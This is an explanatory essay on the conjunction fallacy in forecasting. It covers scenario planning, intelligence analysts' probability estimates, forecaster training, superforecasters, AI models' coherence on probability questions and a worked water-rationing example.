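Defenders of scenario planning can reply that Tetlock tested it on a task it doesn't normally involve. As Bolger and Wright (2016) note in *Use of expert knowledge to anticipate the future*, scenario planners do not usually put numbers on uncertainty. An oil company might write one scenario in which prices collapse and another in which an embargo cuts off supplies, then ask whether its plan for a new refinery would survive both. If an embargo would bankrupt the company, that is useful for managers to know whether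 the probability of an embargo is 5% or 25%.

MIT Sloan Management Review's *How To Make Scenario Planning Stick* (2026) defends scenario planning on the grounds that working through several futures lets leaders test how robust a strategy is and prepare for threats they might otherwise miss. It also concedes that scenario planning is seldom enough by itself, and recommends combining it with adaptable strategies and continued monitoring of the outside world.

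This is a good defence of scenarios as a way to widen thinking, but it doesn't solve the problem. The oil company must still decide how much to spend on preparing for an embargo, and that depends on how likely an embargo is. Bolger and Wright themselves say that planners need to assess uncertainty to decide how much to allocate to each possibility. A manager who has just spent a day on a vivid story about an embargo may overspend on preparing for one, even without writing down a probability.

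One answer is to have one group imagine the futures and another estimate their probabilities. Agachi, Jørgensen and Hickman's *Integrated Strategic Forecasting* describes such a method, developed by the research organisation RAND and the forecasting platform Metaculus. Planners write scenarios, identify the forces behind each one and the signals that would show it approaching, and turn those signals into narrow questions with checkable answers. A crowd of forecasters estimates the probabilities, and the planners use the estimates to revise the scenarios.

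The forecasters don't have to spend a day immersed in the story, which should help. But they still answer specific questions one at a time, which is how the resident's probabilities for the bridge came to total 140%. When the questions cover mutually exclusive outcomes, someone has to check that the answers don't add up to more than 100%.

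## Do trained forecasters and AI models avoid the error, and what reduces it?

Small changes to a question can prevent most conjunction errors, at least when people judge both the plain event and the more detailed one. Tversky and Kahneman showed this with a health survey in which most students had made the error about heart attacks. They gave reworded versions to new groups of students, who also had no training in statistics.

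| What the students estimated | Students | Share who made the error |
|---|---|---|
| Percentages of men | 147 | 65% |
| Percentages, with the share of men over 55 estimated before the combination | 159 | 31% |
| Numbers of men out of 100 | 117 | 25% |
| Numbers out of 100, with the number of men over 55 estimated before the combination | 360 | 11% |

Someone who thinks about 100 men can picture, say, 15 who have had heart attacks and then pick out the older ones, which makes it hard to give an answer above 15. Estimating the number of older men probably helps in a similar way, because it makes the student think of two groups that overlap. Tversky and Kahneman had much less success with the Linda problem, where neither arguments for the right answer nor bets helped much. They suggested that people see the conjunction rule more easily when they think about groups of individuals than about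 combinations of traits.

All of these students estimated both figures, so they could notice a conflict, but the Istanbul forecasters had no second figure to compare. They also had no group to count, because 1983 would happen only once. A forecaster could imagine 10,000 versions of that year and count the ones with a break in relations, but would have to invent them, probably from the same stories that made the scenario seem likely.

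Estimating the chance of the added detail first is easier to apply to a single scenario. A forecaster asked about an invasion of Poland and a break in relations can start with the chance of an invasion, which is an upper limit on the chance of both. This wouldn't catch every error, because the forecaster could stay below that limit and still rate the two together as more likely than a break in relations for any reason.

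### Did a structured technique help intelligence analysts?

After the intelligence failures over the September 11 attacks and Iraq, American law required analysts to use structured techniques. One of the best known is Analysis of Competing Hypotheses, or ACH. The analyst draws a grid with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, and rates how well each piece of evidence fits each explanation. The explanation with the least evidence against it ranks as the most likely, and evidence in favour of an explanation doesn't affect its rank.

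In *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) tested the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) on 50 British intelligence analysts with an average of 14 months' experience. A randomly chosen half learned the technique and used it on the task. The other half worked however they liked and were trained afterwards.

The analysts had to judge which of four fictional tribes a detained person belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and had twelve facts about the detainee, such as language and employment, along with how common each was in each tribe. This let the researchers calculate the right answers: 8%, 15%, 46% and 31%. (The calculation assumes that the twelve facts are unrelated to one another within a tribe.)

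The analysts' four probabilities should have totalled 100%, but the average total was 154% without ACH and 177% with it. The analysts gave the four estimates one after another on the same page, where they could easily have added them up. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile, and the analysts also judged whether the detainee was friendly or hostile. Those two probabilities averaged a total of 98% without ACH and 95% with it, neither significantly different from 100%. This fits support theory, which predicts that people's probabilities will total about 100% for two possibilities but more than 100% for four.

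ACH didn't make the estimates more accurate either. The average gap between an estimate and the calculated answer (the mean absolute error) was 0.21 without ACH and 0.26 with it. Neither this difference nor the difference in totals was statistically significant, so the experiment doesn't show that ACH does harm. ACH did help analysts recognise which facts were most informative, but this didn't improve their probability estimates.

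### Correcting the probabilities afterwards

Mandel and colleagues had more success with arithmetic. They replaced each analyst's four probabilities with the closest set that totalled 100%.

For example, suppose a forecaster gives a bill a 60% chance of passing unchanged, a 35% chance of passing with amendments and a 20% chance of failing. The total is 115%, which is 15 points too high. Taking 5 points from each gives 55%, 30% and 15%. This is the closest coherent set, meaning the one with the smallest sum of squared changes. That sum is 5² + 5² + 5² = 75, compared with 15² = 225 for taking all 15 points from one estimate.

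Dividing each probability by the total, as in the Canada example, gives about 52%, 30% and 17%. The choice of method matters more for rare events. If the forecaster had said 80%, 33% and 2%, taking 5 points from each would push the last figure below zero. The closest coherent set is 73.5%, 26.5% and 0%, which means treating the unlikely outcome as impossible. Dividing by the total would leave that outcome at 1.7%, so this method seems safer for anyone worried about a rare disaster.

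The adjustment reduced the analysts' mean absolute error from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted estimates of all 50 analysts reduced it to 0.09, a total fall of 61%. Groups of only three analysts gained most of the benefit of averaging.

Giving each tribe 25%, without looking at the evidence, would have produced an error of about 0.14. Even after adjustment, the typical analyst did slightly worse than that. Much of the improvement came from pulling extreme answers towards the middle, and averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But the average of all 50 analysts was more accurate than giving every tribe 25%. Larger groups also ranked the tribes more accurately, which didn't happen with random numbers, so the analysts had learned something useful from the evidence. However, the test used only one case, and real forecasters rarely have evidence this neatly measured.

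The adjustment also doesn't show which estimate was wrong. If a vivid story about amendments had raised the amendment estimate from 20% to 35%, the forecaster should cut that estimate by 15 points and leave the other two alone. Taking 5 points from each would leave the amendment estimate too high and make the others too low.

The method works even less well for a plain event and a detailed scenario that includes it. If one person had given the Istanbul averages, 0.14% for a break in relations and 0.47% for an invasion and a break, the closest coherent answer would be 0.305% for both, which implies zero probability of a break without an invasion. A believable answer requires an estimate of how likely a break is without an invasion.

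### What did forecasting training achieve?

The Good Judgment Project, whose researchers included Barbara Mellers and Philip Tetlock, tested the effect of training on forecasts of real events. It competed in a tournament run from 2011 to 2015 by IARPA, the research agency of the American intelligence services. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to receive training or not, and asked them for the probability of events such as Silvio Berlusconi leaving office in Italy before 2012.

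*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes two courses from the tournament's first year, each about 45 minutes long. Scenario training taught people to imagine more futures, use decision trees, avoid predicting too much change and keep the probabilities of mutually exclusive outcomes from totaling more than 100%. Tetlock had found totals above 100% in the Canada exercise. Probability training taught people to start with how often something had happened in similar cases, average estimates from different sources and watch for overconfidence.

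Both courses improved accuracy compared with no training, but it is unclear which was better. Probability training worked better than scenario training in the larger sample. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports no difference in a smaller first-year sample, limited to people who had forecast on more than 30 questions. In that sample, Brier scores improved by 10% with probability training and 11% with scenario training.

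The researchers combined the two courses in the second year, when trained forecasters scored 12% better than untrained ones. The advantage was 6% in the third year and 7% in the fourth, after further changes to the course. These gains are modest. In the first year, for example, the average Brier score fell from 0.42 to 0.38, on a scale where answering 50% to every yes-or-no question would score 0.5. The training was still worthwhile, because it took less than an hour and the benefit lasted for months.

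These scores can't show whether training reduced the conjunction fallacy. Most questions had yes-or-no answers, and forecasters can become more accurate on those without getting better at comparing a scenario with a plain event. Each course also taught several lessons at once. In the fourth year, trained forecasters could tick the principles behind each forecast, and those who cited similar past cases tended to be more accurate. They chose when to cite them, so this doesn't prove that the lesson improved their accuracy. But that would make sense, because past cases give an estimate for the plain event that doesn't depend on which causes come to mind.

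### Are the best forecasters more coherent?

The project called its most accurate 2% of forecasters each year superforecasters. In *How generalizable is good judgment?*, Mellers, Baker and colleagues (2017) gave five probability problems to 67 superforecasters, 90 regular forecasters and 186 undergraduates. All five required Bayes' theorem. In one, a man picks one of two jars at random and draws a plain cookie from it. The first jar holds 30 plain and 10 chocolate-chip cookies, and the second holds 20 of each. The chance that he picked the first jar is therefore 0.75 / (0.75 + 0.50), or 60%.

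On this problem, 55% of the superforecasters were right, compared with 28% of each of the other groups. Across all five problems, between 34% and 78% of superforecasters were right, compared with 13% to 49% of regular forecasters. But superforecasters who got a problem wrong usually missed by about as much as everyone else. It seems that more superforecasters knew or applied the rule, and that those who didn't had no better intuition than other people.

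This is evidence that accurate forecasters tend to be more coherent, but none of the five problems tests the conjunction rule, so a superforecaster who saw only the Istanbul scenario might still overrate it. The evidence also doesn't show why the superforecasters did better, because they had worked in elite teams while the regular forecasters had worked alone and without training.

### Do AI models make the error?

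People now also use AI models to make forecasts, and the evidence on whether these models obey the conjunction rule is mixed. *OptimismBench* (Cho and Koshiyama, 2026) tested five models in English. Gemini Flash 3, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6 never broke the rule, while Claude Haiku 4.5 broke it in 5% of cases and Mistral Large in 10%. These rates are much lower than those in the best-known human experiments, but the problems were different.

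The same models were less coherent in other ways. When the evidence for or against an outcome grew stronger, their estimates moved in the wrong direction in 28 to 33% of comparisons. In a larger test, 16 models separately estimated the chances of success and failure in invented situations, such as a student taking an exam. The two estimates should total 100%, but the models' average totals ranged from about 92% to 117%, and 14 of the 16 were above 100%. The situations had no real outcomes, so the results can't show how accurately the models would forecast.

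In *Are AI Decision Models Biased?*, Imperatrice, Kameneva and colleagues (2026) tested Jev, a model that chooses quickly from a fixed set of answers. They asked it whether a person was more likely to have a certain job, or to have that job and belong to an activist group. Jev answered the original version correctly all 500 times, but it answered an edited version wrongly all 500 times, with an average confidence of about 95% in those wrong answers.

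A model may give nearly the same answer each time it answers a question, so asking it 500 times is less informative than asking 500 people. The follow-up with 30 more scenarios is better evidence. Jev was wrong in 54% of the 15,000 responses there. It was always wrong on nine scenarios and always right on eleven, and on two others it went from always wrong to always right when the answers swapped places. Success on a famous problem doesn't guarantee success on a similar one. Models that reason at length may be more reliable than Jev, but low error rates on one set of questions may not carry over to another.

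### Making each detail justify itself

In the essay *Burdensome Details* (2007), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky considers what the Istanbul forecasters could have done when each saw only one question. His main advice is to treat every added detail as a burden and ask how anyone knows it. For example, if a futurist predicts that China will reject an arms-control agreement and start an arms race, the listener should ask why it would be China. Yudkowsky also says forecasters should be wary of the word "and", cut their estimates by a factor of at least four, and remember that the plain event could happen "for any reason".

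Questioning each detail is good advice, partly because people can do it when they have only one description. A fixed discount for added detail is harder to defend, because a detail that is almost certain to accompany the rest should barely lower the estimate, while an arbitrary one may call for a much larger cut. Looking for the word "and" isn't enough to identify a conjunction, since the California flood scenario didn't use it.

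As a reader commented below the essay, people who describe a detailed future often mean only that something like it will happen. In that case, the forecaster should estimate the chance of the broader event and not dismiss it because the exact story is unlikely.

People can also make the opposite mistake of overlooking outcomes that can happen in many ways. Tversky and Kahneman warned that when a plan's success and failure are equally probable, scenarios make success seem more probable, because it follows a series of likely steps while failure could come about in many unlikely ways. A project with ten independent steps that must all succeed, each with a 95% chance of success, has only about a 60% chance of succeeding overall. Someone who dismissed each possible failure as improbable would badly underestimate the 40% chance of failure.

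### A four-step scenario

An invented example shows how to allow for both risks. A city's water planner puts the chance of rationing next summer at 3%. A colleague then describes a scenario in which a dry winter leaves the reservoir less than half full by May, the neighbouring region refuses to sell water, and the city has to ration it.

The planner gives a dry winter a 30% chance. After a dry winter, the chance of a low reservoir is 50%. If the reservoir is low, the chance that the neighbours refuse to sell is 40%, and if all of that happens, the chance of rationing is 70%. Each probability after the first assumes that the earlier steps have happened, so the planner can multiply them to get the chance of the whole scenario: 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 0.042, or 4.2%.

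That is higher than the original 3% for rationing from any cause, so the planner's estimates break the conjunction rule. Raising the 3% to 4.2% would remove the contradiction but would assume that rationing can't happen any other way. The planner therefore adds the other ways it could happen, defined so that they don't overlap.

| Route to rationing | First calculation | After checking the records |
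|---|---|---|
| The colleague's scenario | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 4.2% | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.70 = 2.5% |
| The same drought, but the neighbours sell water and it isn't enough | 0.30 × 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 1.8% | 0.30 × 0.30 × 0.60 × 0.20 = 1.1% |
| Anything else, such as contamination or a burst main | 0.85 × 0.04 = 3.4% | 0.91 × 0.04 = 3.6% |
| Rationing for any reason | 9.4% | 7.2% |

The 0.85 in the third row is the chance that the city avoids a dry winter followed by a low reservoir, and the 0.04 is the chance of rationing in that case. The first total, 9.4%, is more than three times the planner's original estimate, and although it is coherent, it could still be wrong.

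The planner can check these estimates against the city's records. The reservoir was less than half full in May in 5 of the last 50 years, or 10%, but the planner's first two steps alone imply 15%. With no reason to expect next year to be unusual, the planner lowers the chance of a low reservoir after a dry winter from 50% to 30%. The new total for rationing, 7.2%, is also closer to the historical rate of 6%, or 3 of those 50 summers. The planner might reasonably settle on 7% for rationing and 2.5% for the colleague's scenario. The chance of no rationing must then be 93%, so a separate estimate of 97% would need correcting.

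The records matter because multiplication can magnify small mistakes. If each of the four probabilities in the scenario were a fifth too low, their product would be less than half the correct value. Adding routes can instead make the estimate too high. If the planner split "anything else" into a dozen specific accidents and judged each separately, their total might rise well above 3.6%, just as the experts' totals rose in the Canada exercise.
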